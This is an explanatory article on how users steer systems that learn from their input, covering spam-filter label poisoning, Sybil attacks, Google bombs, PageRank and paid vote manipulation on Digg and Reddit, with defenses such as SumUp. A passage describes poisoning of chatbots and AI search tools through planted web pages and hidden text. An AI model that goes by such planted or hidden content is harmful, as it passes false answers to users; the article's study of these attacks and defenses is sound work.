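# Manipulation of systems that learn directly from user input

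## Systems that learn from their users, and how users can steer them

Many online services use their visitors' behaviour to decide what the next visitor will see. Search engines rank pages partly by other people's links to them. Vote-ranked news sites put the most popular submissions on the front page, traffic maps infer congestion from drivers' phones, and some companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings of answers. This spares the operator a large staff of editors, but it also lets the public change the service. If enough users act together, or one person acts through enough accounts, the ranking, map or model changes for everybody. Groups have done this on purpose since the early 2000s, sometimes as a joke or a protest and sometimes for money.

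### The loop

All of these services run the same loop. Users act, and the service records some of what they do as a learning signal: a link, vote, query, GPS trace, message or rating that the system treats as an instruction. An aggregation rule then combines many users' signals into one result, which everyone sees and which influences what users do next. The rule can be as simple as a count or as complex as training a neural network.

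Webmail providers, for example, train their spam filters on labels from users, who occasionally mark a message as spam or move one out of the spam folder. Attenberg (2009) explained in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* that most users contribute very little, though together they supply many millions of emails a day. But anyone can open an account, including spammers, who can then label their own mail as legitimate.

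*Spam or ham?*, a study of four months of voting data from a large webmail provider, described spammers who used bots to control large numbers of hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes kept the spammers' sending addresses in use for longer. Bursztein (2018), of Google, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* at least four large attempts to skew the Gmail filter in this way between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. In both cases, the attackers used a button available to every user, so they did not have to break into the provider's servers.

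### Three mechanisms that people call learning

"Learning from users" can mean any of three mechanisms, and both the damage an attack does and the way to repair it depend on which one the service uses.

The simplest system that learns from its users is a live count or ranking. A server adds up the votes or links for each item and sorts the items by total. A new vote can change the order within seconds. If the operator later identifies fraudulent votes, it can remove them and recount.

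A second mechanism is a store of past text. The program saves what people write, searches the store when a new message arrives, and builds its reply from the text that fits. Language models today often use a related method, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds passages in a database and gives them to the model with the user's question. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that this lets an operator change the information a system uses without retraining the model. An outsider who can write to the store can change that information too. The operator can repair the store by deleting the offending passages if they can be found.

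The third is a model with trained parameters. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine its output, and training adjusts them until the output fits a set of examples. A single user's contribution leaves no separate entry that an operator could delete, so the usual remedies are to restore an earlier version or retrain without the bad data. Under online learning, the operator updates the model as each new input arrives. Under batch retraining, the operator collects and filters inputs, then trains and tests a new version before release. In the meantime, users interact with a frozen model, whose parameters do not change. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), providers of large language models that learn from ratings generally follow the batch pattern, logging the ratings, pooling them, and periodically updating the model for all users.

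All of these differ from a reply that depends only on the current conversation. A chatbot whose training has ended may still use a nickname a user gives it, or repeat a user's false claim ten lines later. This looks like learning, but the claim is only part of the text the model is processing, and a stranger who opens a new conversation will see no trace of it. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, uses the term "persistent world" for a system without isolation between users, where one person's input can alter the replies that others receive, either through continuous training or because the system takes in data that an attacker controls. A screenshot of a chatbot making an offensive remark is therefore weak evidence that users have taught it anything, and asking the same question from a fresh account is a better test.

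### Kinds of manipulation

In coordinated manipulation, several accounts act together, by agreement or under central control, to make a system's shared output differ from what independent use would produce. For example, the members of a forum might all search for the same phrase at the same hour so that a search engine starts suggesting it.

That definition doesn't require bad intentions. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) treat users who coordinate changes to shared data as a complement to regulation and corporate design choices. *Performative Prediction* (2023) surveys strategies that gig workers might use to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms, or that listeners might use to win more exposure for underrepresented musicians. For music, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found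 that a group could steer recommendations by editing its own playlists while leaving other users' recommendations largely intact. It contrasts these authentic traces with the artificial and sometimes malicious inputs of typical attacks. The distinction is fair when judging the people involved, although it may matter less to a passenger who pays the higher fare. It doesn't affect the aggregation rule, since each vote raises a count by one whatever the reason for it.

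Several narrower terms describe how a group gets its members, real or fake. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many users by running many accounts or devices, as when an author opens fifty accounts and votes for his own article from each. In brigading, real people arrive together from elsewhere to vote or post in one place. In 2017, according to Bursztein, a group of users of the message board 4chan tried to hurt the CNN app's standing in the Apple and Google stores by leaving thousands of one-star ratings. Astroturfing is organised activity that its organisers present as spontaneous public interest, as when a company pays for two hundred enthusiastic comments on its own product.

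Data poisoning means supplying training data chosen to change what a model learns, and the false "not spam" reports are an example. The term is defined by the target of the attack, whatever the size of the crowd. These labels overlap, so a single campaign can be a Sybil attack, astroturfing and data poisoning at once.

Poisoning a model requires control over its training process, and an operator that trains on user input gives a small part of that control to every account holder. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires this control, which is true for a model trained on a closed collection of data.

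### Why cheap accounts matter

Most of the rules above count accounts, although their designers care about people. *The Sybil Attack*, a short 2002 paper by the Microsoft researcher John Douceur, examines this gap. It considers networks of computers that have no central authority and know one another only through messages. Such networks often guard against a dishonest member by giving the same job to several members. This precaution fails if those members are actually one machine using different names, an attack that takes its name from the paper.

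According to Douceur, the only direct way for two strangers on a network to prove that they are distinct is to perform a task that one of them could not manage alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same short period. He proved that an attacker with ρ times the computing resources of the weakest honest participant can still present g = ρ identities, because the attacker can pass ρ times over any test that the weakest participant can pass. If the network does not test everybody simultaneously, there is no limit on the number of identities, since the attacker can pass the test under one name and then reuse the same resources to pass it under the next. Vouching does not solve the problem, because if q accepted members can admit a newcomer, an attacker who has obtained q identities can admit any number of others.

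If a voting system can tolerate a fraction φ of dishonest identities, and each dishonest actor can run g of them, then it can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of dishonest actors. For example, suppose a voting rule gives sound results as long as no more than 10% of accounts are dishonest. If each dishonest actor runs 50 accounts, the rule breaks down once about 0.2% of participants are dishonest.

Douceur allowed one exception, a trusted authority that vouches for each identity. A company that runs a website could in principle be that authority and inspect everyone's passport, but most platforms settle for a code sent by text message and so rely on telephone companies to establish who is a separate person. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index by researchers at Cambridge that tracks what vendors charge for text-message verifications on more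 than 500 platforms in 197 countries. In the year to July 2025 the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules on photo identification.

Fifty American verifications would thus cost about $13, and fifty Japanese ones nearly $250. The real cost is higher because platforms block many of the accounts. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US accounts on Facebook, one large vendor's service worked in only 21% of attempts, though another's worked in over 90%. Still, the cost is low enough that limiting each account to one vote offers little protection by itself. Even if stricter identity checks reduce Sybil attacks, they don't prevent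 brigading, because every account involved belongs to a real person.

### Fifty inputs on a quiet item and on a busy one

How much 50 accounts can change a result depends heavily on how many other people use the same item. Suppose a service shows each item's average rating over the past day, ordinary users give an average of four stars out of five, and a group submits 50 one-star ratings.

On an item with 20 ordinary ratings a day, the group's 50 ratings make up 71% of the total and lower the average from 4.0 to about 1.9. On an item with 20,000 ordinary ratings a day, the same 50 make up 0.25% of the total and lower the average to 3.99, a change no visitor would notice. The group would need 50,000 ratings a day to lower the busier item's average as much. At the American price for verifications, with one account per rating, the cost would rise from $13 to $13,000.

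A query, road, phrase or topic is thinly used when it has so little ordinary activity that a few inputs decide the result. A large service can have many such items, and its overall popularity does not protect them. On a search engine that serves hundreds of millions of people, only 20 a day may search for the name of a local councillor. Thinly used items are also easier to manipulate when a service looks for sudden growth instead of totals, because 50 extra inputs are a rise of 250% on an item that normally gets 20 a day, but only 0.25% on one that gets 20,000.

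A share of 0.25% is not always harmless. The calculation holds for counts and averages, where each input has the same small effect, but a trained model can respond far more strongly to a few well-chosen examples. In an early demonstration, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley made an email filter called SpamBayes useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. For language models, Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the absolute number of malicious examples matters more than their proportion. If so, adding a large amount of honest data dilutes the attack much less than one would expect.

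### Five questions about any such system

Much of a system's exposure can be read from its design, before anybody attacks it, by asking five questions.

Systems differ in who may contribute, from anyone with a browser to only people whose identity the operator has checked, and this determines how hard it is to cast a first fake vote. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* tells security reviewers to ask whether a product trains on user input and how that input is validated.

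An operator can limit one user's influence by capping the number of examples per user, or by giving each further example from the same user less weight. Bursztein recommends both. Trust weighting goes further and weights each contribution by the contributor's record. One way to build that record is to mix in control items, which are questions with known answers, among the real ones. If a new account's rating counted for a tenth of an established account's, the group's 50 ratings on the quiet item would weigh as much as five and the group's share would drop from 71% to 20%, but honest newcomers would also lose nine tenths of their vote.

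A delay between receiving user input and learning from it gives the operator time to notice an attack, and it denies attackers the quick feedback they could use to improve their method. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the best-known poisoning incidents to continuous updating, including that of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company took down within a day of its release in 2016. But spammers may change a campaign from one hour to the next, and a filter that waited a month for retraining would let most of it through.

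Users have an incentive to manipulate a system that learns from them when other people see the results, and the incentive grows with the number of people who see them. If a user's labels affect only that user's own inbox, a spammer who mislabels mail just makes his own filter worse.

Operators can check what a system has learned before they release the result. Microsoft's guidance frames the problem as a question: "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" Bursztein suggests comparing the new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and refusing to release any version that fails on a "golden" set of examples with known answers. Both tests need time between learning and release, which a live count does not allow. They also work best against broad damage. A golden set that represents ordinary traffic will contain few or no rarely used items, so an attack on one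 of those items could pass the test without changing the score.

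## Google bombs: steering search through links

In its early years, Google treated a link from one web page to another as a vote for the second page. Anyone with a website could add links, and in 2001 bloggers began using them to put somebody else's page at the top of the results for an insulting phrase. They called this Google bombing. It exploited two features that Google's founders had described in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998): PageRank, a score for each page's importance, and the use of anchor text, the clickable words of a link, as a description of the linked page.

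### How PageRank scores a page

PageRank scores a page by the links that lead to it. A link from an important page counts for more than a link from an obscure one, and a page that links to many others divides its influence among them. If pages T1 to Tn link to page A, and C(T) is the number of links going out of page T, then

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

Brin and Page usually set d, the damping factor, to 0.85. They explained the formula with an imaginary surfer who clicks links at random but occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. With d at 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time and jumps the other 15%. Because of the jumps, even a page that nobody links to has a score of 0.15.

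Take a web of four pages, in which A links to B and C, B links to C, C links to A, and D links to C. Each score depends on other scores, so the computer starts every page at 1 and applies the formula again and again until the numbers settle. In the first round C gets 0.15 + 0.85 × (1/2 + 1 + 1) = 2.275, while D drops to 0.15. In the second round C's high score lifts A to 2.08, and C itself falls back to 1.19. The final scores are:

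| Page | Incoming links | PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| A | One, from C | 1.49 |
| B | One, from A | 0.78 |
| C | Three, from A, B and D | 1.58 |
| D | None | 0.15 |

A scores nearly twice as much as B, although each has one incoming link. A's link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links only to A and so passes on all its influence. B's link comes from A, which splits its influence between B and C.

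Manipulators can exploit the minimum score because pages, like accounts, are easy to make. A new page with no incoming links and one outgoing link passes on 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, so a hundred such pages pass on nearly 13. Businesses tried this with link farms, networks of sites that existed only to link to a customer's page. According to Byrne (2004), an Australian technology journalist, they had little success because Google had learned to discount some kinds of manipulative links.

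### The words of a link

Anchor text, the words of a link, made it possible to tie a politician to an insult, which PageRank could not do by itself because it takes no account of what a visitor is searching for. Most search engines of the 1990s credited the words of a link only to the page where the link appeared, but Google also credited them to the page the link pointed to. Brin and Page did this because other people often describe a page more accurately than its owner does, and because links can describe things that a text search can't read, such as images. In their example, a search for "bill clinton", the first result was the White House website. Google had not downloaded the site and identified it from the words that other sites used when linking to it.

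This method assumes that a link's anchor text describes the target page well and that the link is an endorsement by the person who made it. *Link analysis* (2009), a textbook chapter, states both assumptions as intuitions and adds that the second doesn't always hold. Neither holds in a Google bomb, because the participants aren't recommending the page or describing what is on it.

To rank pages for a one-word query, the 1998 program counted how often the word appeared in each page's title, address, text and incoming links, and gave each kind of match its own weight. Repeating the word raised a page's score proportionally at first, but the gain levelled off until further repetitions added nothing. The program combined this score with PageRank to get the final order.

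The levelling-off made it hard to win a popular query through repetition, but the first few dozen links still counted fully. Suppose the effect of anchor text stops growing at 50 links. If almost nobody has used a phrase in a link before, 50 bloggers can give their target page the maximum effect while every rival stays near zero. On a search for "Microsoft", the company's own site is already at the maximum, so the bloggers can at best match it on anchor text, and the company still has its name in the title and a much higher PageRank. Byrne similarly concluded that a protest page would need links from an enormous number of sites, or from a few very prominent ones, to rank beside Microsoft.

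In the summer of 2005, Tatum asked undergraduates at the University of Washington to get a page about a social issue to the top of Google (*Deconstructing Google bombs*, 2005). They chose the search phrase "issues that matter" and got the site of a project about libraries and September 11 to the top. Tatum concluded that a bomb needed surprisingly few people if the search term was uncommon. Common words were harder to capture. A reader of a Google engineer's blog reported that acquaintances in Lithuania had tried with the local word for beer and got no higher than fourth.

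### From "talentless hack" to "miserable failure"

People had noticed odd search results before the prank had a name. In 1999, according to Tatum, a search for "more evil than Satan" returned Microsoft's home page. Two years later, the columnist Adam Mathes saw that a friend's website came up for "internet rockstar" because other people had used those words to link to it. On April 6, 2001, he asked his readers, many of whom kept blogs, to link to the site of another friend, Andy Pressman, with the words "talentless hack". Byrne found that Pressman's site reached first place within days and stayed there for at least eleven months.

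Mathes told his readers that the links had to come from many different sites, because repeating a link on a single page would have no effect. A Google bomb therefore needed many real volunteers. Byrne saw this as the difference between Google bombs and link farms, in which one company pretends to be many people.

The best-known Google bomb began with a campaign slogan. In September 2003 Dick Gephardt, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for president, called George W. Bush "a miserable failure". George Johnston, a computer programmer and blogger in Bellevue, Washington, then led an effort to link those words to Bush's biography on the White House website. The biography took about six weeks to become Google's first result for the phrase. Conservative bloggers responded by linking the same words to Michael Moore, Jimmy Carter and Hillary Clinton.

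In January 2004, the search analyst Danny Sullivan estimated in ClickZ's *Google's (and Inktomi's) Miserable Failure* that the campaign had used a few hundred links at most. Tatum later counted 2,690 links to the biography from about 1,000 separate domains. Government sites made up 43% of those domains and had ordinary reasons to link to the president. Blogs and personal pages made up another 43%, or about 430 domains, and most of them were taking part in a Google bomb. That roughly matches Sullivan's estimate, though Tatum's count also includes people pushing other phrases, such as "worst president ever". The government links had probably already given the page a high PageRank, in which case the bloggers only had to link to it using their chosen phrase.

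A group could also use the technique to displace a result it objected to. In March 2004 a New York estate agent, Steven Weinstock, found that an anti-Semitic site came first in a search for "Jew". He started a petition to have it removed, but Google refused. Daniel Sieradski, who edited a website on Jewish culture, instead proposed linking the word to its Wikipedia article, which took first place in about a month. Although the word is common, Google said in a statement quoted by Byrne that it had previously appeared in only about one of every 10 million searches. The company added that Jewish organisations were more likely to write "Jewish".

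### Why Google waited until 2007

Google at first defended the results. In December 2003 its director for technology, Craig Silverstein, told the *New York Times* that the prank didn't hurt users because it didn't displace any clearly legitimate site for "miserable failure". "We just reflect the opinion on the Web," he said. Sheppard (2009), a conservative media critic, later quoted that remark against the company.

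Sullivan rejected both claims. He wrote in ClickZ that a few hundred people could hardly speak for millions of web users, and that the bomb had pushed aside useful pages. In three weeks Gephardt's campaign site had fallen from third place to seventh, and an *Atlantic Monthly* article about the slogan from second to sixth. He considered most bombs harmless, but this one affected a phrase from a presidential race.

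By September 2005 Google had stopped calling the top result for "failure" public opinion. Mayer (2005), in *Googlebombing 'failure'*, responded to users who had complained that the result showed political bias at Google. She called it the work of "determined pranksters" and said that the company did not condone the practice but was reluctant to change results by hand. She also maintained that such pranks did not affect the overall quality of search.

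Those complaints eventually changed Google's mind. In *A quick word about Googlebombs*, Moulton and Carattini (2007) announced on January 25 an algorithm that would reduce the effect of many bombs and usually return articles about the prank instead of its target. Google knew of fewer than a hundred well-known bombs, nearly all on obscure phrases, and had given them low priority. It acted to protect its reputation, because more and more people assumed that the results were Google's own opinion or that its staff had chosen them by hand. In the comments on his post *Algorithm to reduce Googlebomb impact*, the Google engineer Matt Cutts said that the company kept getting emails from people who thought it was behind the pranks.

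Moulton and Carattini preferred an algorithm to manual edits partly because it would work in many languages, and Cutts soon gave the example of a Dutch Googlebomb, for "raar kapsel" ("strange haircut"), that had stopped working because of it. He distinguished Googlebombs, in which people push someone else's site up for a query, from ordinary search optimisation, in which a site tries to raise its own ranking. The new algorithm did not target ordinary optimisation, and by Cutts's definition the anti-Semitic site had never been a Googlebomb.

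Google did not publish the test it used to distinguish a bomb from honest linking. According to Search Engine Land's *George W. Bush*, observers widely assumed that the test looked for an unusually large number of links whose words did not appear on the target page. An accident after the fix supports this: Bush's page briefly contained the word "failure", returned to the top results for it, and disappeared again once the word was gone. But the test can't have been that simple, because Cutts's readers noticed that a search for "click here" still led to Adobe's download page for Acrobat Reader. Thousands of sites had used those words to link to the page, which did not contain them.

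### What detection missed

Cutts explained in *Detecting Googlebombs* in January 2009 that the fix had two parts. A detection program looked for bombs, and a mitigation program reduced the effect of those already found. Mitigation ran all the time. Detection had to process Google's entire index of the web, so the company ran it only about five or six times in 2008. A new bomb could therefore work for weeks before the next run, or longer if that run missed it.

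Detection also seems to have been tied to particular phrases. In February 2008, a year after the fix, Search Engine Land found Bush's page ranking for "who is a failure". Adding a few words to a search phrase or changing its word order could apparently bring back a result that the fix had suppressed.

A detection run in December 2008 also missed the word "failure," and on January 7, 2009, Sullivan noticed that Bush's page was ranking for it again. Cutts said a possible reason was that both the pattern of links on the web and the way Google collects pages change over time.

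After Barack Obama took office, the new White House website redirected visitors from Bush's old biography to Obama's. Sullivan explained in Search Engine Land's *Obama Is “Failure” At Google & “Miserable Failure” At Yahoo* that this was a permanent redirect, which signals to search engines that the new page replaces the old one. Obama's page therefore inherited the links that bloggers had made to insult Bush. On the morning of January 23, it ranked first on Google for "failure". Eric Baillargeon, a blogger in Montreal, had also started a friendly bomb that made the same page the top result for "cheerful achievement", a phrase that had hardly appeared on the web before.

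Several national newspapers covered the story that day, and by late afternoon Obama's page no longer ranked for "failure". Cutts confirmed that Google had rerun detection because of the public discussion. This time the program flagged both phrases, and searches for them began to return commentary on the prank. In *Detecting New "Googlebombs"* (2009), a post on Google's policy blog, he wrote that Google didn't run the program more often because it used computing power and real bombs were rare.

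The old links still affected Yahoo's results more than five years after the bloggers made them. In late January, Yahoo was still listing Obama's page for "miserable failure". By January 30 the White House had redirected the old address to Bush's new biography, and less than two weeks later Yahoo had Bush in first place again.

### Did the fix favour Obama?

The quick repair angered some of Bush's supporters. Fox News' *Unlike Bush's Google Bomb, Google Quickly Defuses Obama's* pointed out that Google had taken four years to deal with the bomb against Bush but only days for the one against Obama. Sheppard found this suspicious because Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had publicly supported Obama's campaign and had just attended a meeting at the White House.

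Google replied that it had no detection algorithm in 2003, while in 2009 it only had to run an existing one. Cutts added that the company would not have changed anything by hand if the algorithm had found nothing. As evidence, he cited the December 2008 run, when the algorithm missed "failure" and Google left the result alone. He also told Baillargeon that Google could not choose which bombs to defuse, and the rerun did defuse the flattering one along with the insulting one.

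*Google-Bombing Obama* (Lewis, 2009) dismissed the political explanation as silly, since Google would have much better ways to slant its results. Sullivan also gave the company the benefit of the doubt, telling Fox News that a friend of Obama's at Google would not have waited until after the inauguration.

Comparing four years with a few days is unfair, because the four years include deciding on and building a tool, while the few days cover only its use. The fix had also kept Bush's page out of the results for "miserable failure" during his last two years in office. The events of that January support the critics better. Sullivan had informally told Google that "failure" was again leading to Bush's page, and he got no reply. About two weeks later, with Obama's name on the result and reporters writing about it, Google ran the program within hours. Press attention explains this at least as well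 as political sympathy does. Still, the neutrality of an automatic test depends on how people decide when to run it, and Google's staff decided in response to the news.

### From counting links to reading pages

The Los Angeles Times' *Bush administration hands off ‘failure’ Google bombs to Obama* (2009) called Google bombing "an old-school prank". Some groups later targeted the suggestions under the search box instead of the results. But the weakness behind Google bombing has returned in AI search tools, which apply the retrieval method described earlier to the open web. In tests in 2025 and 2026, planted web pages changed the answers these tools gave.

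Google bombs and planted pages both work best on rare queries. Moulton and Carattini explained that a Google bomb could succeed partly because no relevant results existed for the phrase. Similarly, when few people have written about a question, an AI search tool may find only one page on it, and if that page is false, the tool has no other source that contradicts it. On a widely covered question, a planted page has to compete with many others.

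A Google bomb needed links from dozens or hundreds of sites because Google's program counted them. Links may still influence which pages an AI search tool finds, but the language model then works from the text of those pages. One person with one page may therefore be enough to manipulate its answers on an obscure subject.

This also makes the 2007 defence less useful. If observers were right about how it worked, it looked for links whose words did not match the target page. A planted page is written to match the question and may have no incoming links, so there is no mismatch to find. The operator has to judge whether the text is true, or at least whether its publisher is reliable, which is much harder than counting links. Hidden text is a further risk, because a language model that receives the full text of a page may process passages that visitors cannot see. Brin and Page complained in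 1998 that site owners were using such text to manipulate search engines.

A planted page is also harder to notice in AI search. The target of a Google bomb appeared in a list of results, and a visitor to the White House's biography of the president could see that it did not contain the word "failure". An AI search tool turns its sources into a single answer, so a reader who doesn't open them may never learn that the answer came from one page. People mistook Google's results for the company's opinion even when those results were only links to other people's sites, and they have more reason to make that mistake when the company's own product generates the answer.

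## Votes on Digg and Reddit

Taking part in a Google bomb required a website on which to put the link. On Digg, which Kevin Rose founded in 2004, and on its rival Reddit, anyone with an account could influence what strangers read by clicking a button. Users submitted links to articles and voted on one another's submissions, and software used the votes to choose which links appeared on the front page. Digg's front page alone drew several million views a day, so people soon began paying for votes.

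### From votes to a front page

Digg's users called a vote for an article a "digg" and a vote against it a "bury". The software marked some submissions as popular and moved them to the front page. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) analysed the site's voting records from its launch to September 2008. Users had submitted about 6.5 million articles, of which 137,480, or 2%, became popular. Half of all articles received at most two diggs, while the popular ones averaged 862. Digg kept its formula secret to make manipulation harder, but the researchers inferred from the records that the number of diggs was an important factor in promotion.

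Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, each on its own topic. Its formula for "hot" posts became public with its source code, and Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, explains it term by term. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the score is

log₁₀(U − D) + t / 45,000

where U is the number of upvotes, D is the number of downvotes, and t is the time of posting, in seconds since a fixed moment on December 8, 2005. The base-10 logarithm of 1 is 0, of 10 is 1 and of 100 is 2, so the first term rises by one whenever the net votes increase tenfold.

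The second term never changes once a post is submitted. Older posts fall in the ranking because newer ones start with one more point for every 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) between them. A post submitted at 8 a.m. with 100 net votes has the same score as one submitted at 8:30 p.m. that day with ten.

Going from one net vote to ten adds a point to the score, as much as going from ten to 100. The table shows how much nine extra upvotes add to the score of posts that start with different numbers of votes. The last column gives the delay in posting that would raise the score by the same amount.

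| Net votes before | Net votes after | Gain in score | Same gain as posting later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.000 | 12.5 hours |
| 10 | 19 | 0.279 | 3.5 hours |
| 100 | 109 | 0.037 | 28 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,009 | 0.004 | 3 minutes |

Nine accounts can greatly improve a new post's prospects but have almost no effect on an established post. Designers accept this because popularity itself attracts votes. *Trending / Hot / Best Sorting algorithm*, the documentation for Lemmy, an alternative to Reddit, justifies using a logarithm because votes "tend to snowball". The logarithm stops a few early successes from dominating the page, but it also gives the earliest voters most of the influence.

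An older version of Reddit's formula made it even easier to push a new post down the ranking. In the code that GitHub user alfg (2012) posted as *Reddit ranking algorithm*, the time term turned negative when downvotes outnumbered upvotes. That term was about 4,470 in April 2012, so a new post with one more downvote than upvotes scored about −4,470 and fell below every post with a positive balance, including posts several years old. In the version Miller explains, the time term is always positive, and a post with one surplus downvote scores the same as a post with one surplus upvote.

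Reddit doesn't disclose exactly how it ranks posts on r/popular, the feed that serves as its front page. For *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2026), Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the feed's top 100 posts every two minutes for 11 months, ending in February 2023, and followed a random sample of 10,000 posts. The number of comments, along with recent commenting and voting, best predicted how long a post stayed on the feed and whether it climbed. The median post had received 396 votes in the previous ten minutes but only 12 comments. Fifty fake votes would add about 13% to that voting, while fifty fake comments would multiply the commenting by about five. But comments take more effort than votes, and readers can see them.

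### One vote attracts others

Early votes also influence people directly, because later visitors see the score before they vote. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured this on a Reddit-like news site that they could not name for legal reasons. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive a false upvote, a false downvote or no false vote, so the quality of the comments could not explain any later difference between the groups.

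The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, according to MIT News, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. False downvotes also attracted more downvotes, but enough other users responded with upvotes to cancel the effect. False upvotes attracted more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics or IT.

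*Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reported that false votes brought more people to vote and also raised the proportion of upvotes within the same groups of users. At least part of the effect therefore came from people changing their opinions, and there was little evidence that false upvotes had simply drawn in people already inclined to approve. If an operator deletes a fake vote and recounts, the honest votes it attracted remain.

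*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) reports a similar experiment on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, the researchers' program selected 93,019 new posts and gave each one an upvote, a downvote or no vote at random. It delayed some of the votes by up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the final scores, and the researchers subtracted their own votes before comparing the scores.

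One extra upvote raised a Reddit post's final score by 11% on average, and one extra downvote lowered it by 5%. Posts given the extra upvote averaged just over 32 points, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, so that upvote led to about three more net votes. Whether the vote came immediately or an hour later made little difference.

An extra upvote raised average scores, but it rarely helped an individual post. Half of all posts ended with a score of two or less, and an extra upvote did not change that median. The gain came mostly from the few posts that became popular, as an extra upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points. A manipulator would usually gain nothing by upvoting one post, but could expect some gain from upvoting hundreds. Honest votes are also scarce relative to the size of the audience. Glenski and colleagues estimated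 that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view.

### Votes for sale

Researchers with funding from Radio Free Asia used fake accounts to test how much a small operation could do on Reddit, and later apologised. Vice reported that they easily got posts onto the front page of r/netsec, a computer security subreddit. They had less success on r/worldnews, which has far more active users, but could still push a post down from 70 points to 30. They recommended downvoting a post as soon as possible, while its score could still fall low enough to hide it from readers.

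Buying votes was also easy. In December 2016 the journalists Phil Harper and Jay McGregor revealed that they had put two invented stories on "the front page of Reddit" for less than $200, according to SiliconANGLE's *Move over, Facebook* (2016). They bought the votes from a teenager in New Zealand. His program logged in and out of thousands of purchased accounts from thousands of internet addresses, according to HotHardware's *Reddit Has A Fake News Problem Too With Front Page Hits*. When readers pointed out one story's bad grammar, the two men used the program to downvote the comments. HotHardware reported that this story reached the front page of a subreddit, which is an easier target than the front page of the whole site.

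McGregor then approached marketing agencies under a cover story. The Hustle's *#Fakecomments* reported that one agency charged about $1,300 a month for "unlimited conversation and vote manipulation".

Some buyers used Reddit votes to attract press coverage. In The Next Web (2017), a firm called Hack PR described buying upvotes for a story on r/politics, which became the most popular post there. The firm then sent the link anonymously to more than 20,000 media contacts. By its own count, over 50 outlets covered the story within days. The firm had an interest in exaggerating its success, and the mass mailing may have contributed more to the coverage than the votes did. But the bought votes gave journalists apparent proof of public interest, which is the purpose of astroturfing.

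According to Tran and colleagues, people who sold promotion on Digg told interviewers that they usually avoided obvious junk. Fewer than a hundred articles reached the front page each day, so an advertisement would have stood out. Instead, the sellers promoted ordinary or even good articles for paying customers, or tried to raise their own standing on the site.

Digg also let users follow one another and browse everything a person had submitted, so users with many followers had likely early voters. If a group of friends agreed to vote for all of one another's submissions, their votes would look much like those of people who happened to share the same tastes.

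Brigading is ambiguous in the same way. *BUSTED* (2024), published in October by the conservative outlet The Federalist, alleged that Kamala Harris's presidential campaign was organising votes on Reddit through the chat service Discord. The claim has not been established. Such coordination would be hard for a voting system to detect, because volunteers may sincerely like the posts they vote for.

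### Counting votes through friendships

SumUp, a system designed by Tran and colleagues, limits fake votes without having to identify fake accounts. It relies on links between users who know each other. An attacker can open a thousand accounts and link them all together, but to connect them to the rest of the network, he has to persuade honest users to link to at least one. Tran and colleagues call the links from honest users to the attacker's accounts "attack edges".

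For each article, the program starts from a trusted user, called the vote collector, and searches for a path of links from that person to each voter. Every vote uses one unit of capacity on each link along its path, and the program ignores a vote if it finds no path with capacity left. If every link had a capacity of one, an attacker with three attack edges could get at most three votes counted, however many accounts he had.

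If every link could carry only one vote, the collector's own few links would fill up and the program would miss most honest votes. SumUp solves this by distributing tickets outward from the collector. The number of tickets depends on how many honest people are likely to vote. A link's capacity is the number of tickets sent along it plus one, so links close to the collector can carry many votes. More distant links, where an attacker is more likely to be, receive no tickets and can carry only one vote.

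Fake members can still vouch for one another, as Douceur warned, but all their votes must pass through the same few attack edges.

In simulations on social networks copied from YouTube and Flickr, SumUp counted more than 90% of honest votes and about one fake vote per attack edge. SybilLimit, an earlier design, let through about 30 fake votes per attack edge. SumUp did much worse when an attacker had a direct link to the collector. In one such test with 400 honest voters, the attacker got 800 fake votes through in the first round. After the collector flagged those votes as false, SumUp reduced the link's capacity, and the attacker could then get at most 97 through.

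The researchers then applied SumUp to Digg's records, with Rose as the vote collector. They expected it to count at least 90% of the diggs on ordinary articles. For about 800 popular articles, it counted less than half. They inspected 30 of these at random and found signs of an attack on 15. One sign, found on ten of the 15, was that more than 30% of the diggs came from accounts registered on the day the article was submitted. The researchers also sampled 30 of the 41 articles for which SumUp counted less than 20% of the diggs, and found signs of an attack on 20.

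Buries by Digg users provided a further check on SumUp. Articles received more buries after becoming popular if SumUp had counted a smaller share of their earlier diggs, which suggests that readers disliked them. On five articles, one voter had links to about 30 other accounts that voted for the same article. These accounts were all created on the day the article was submitted, and they had similar usernames.

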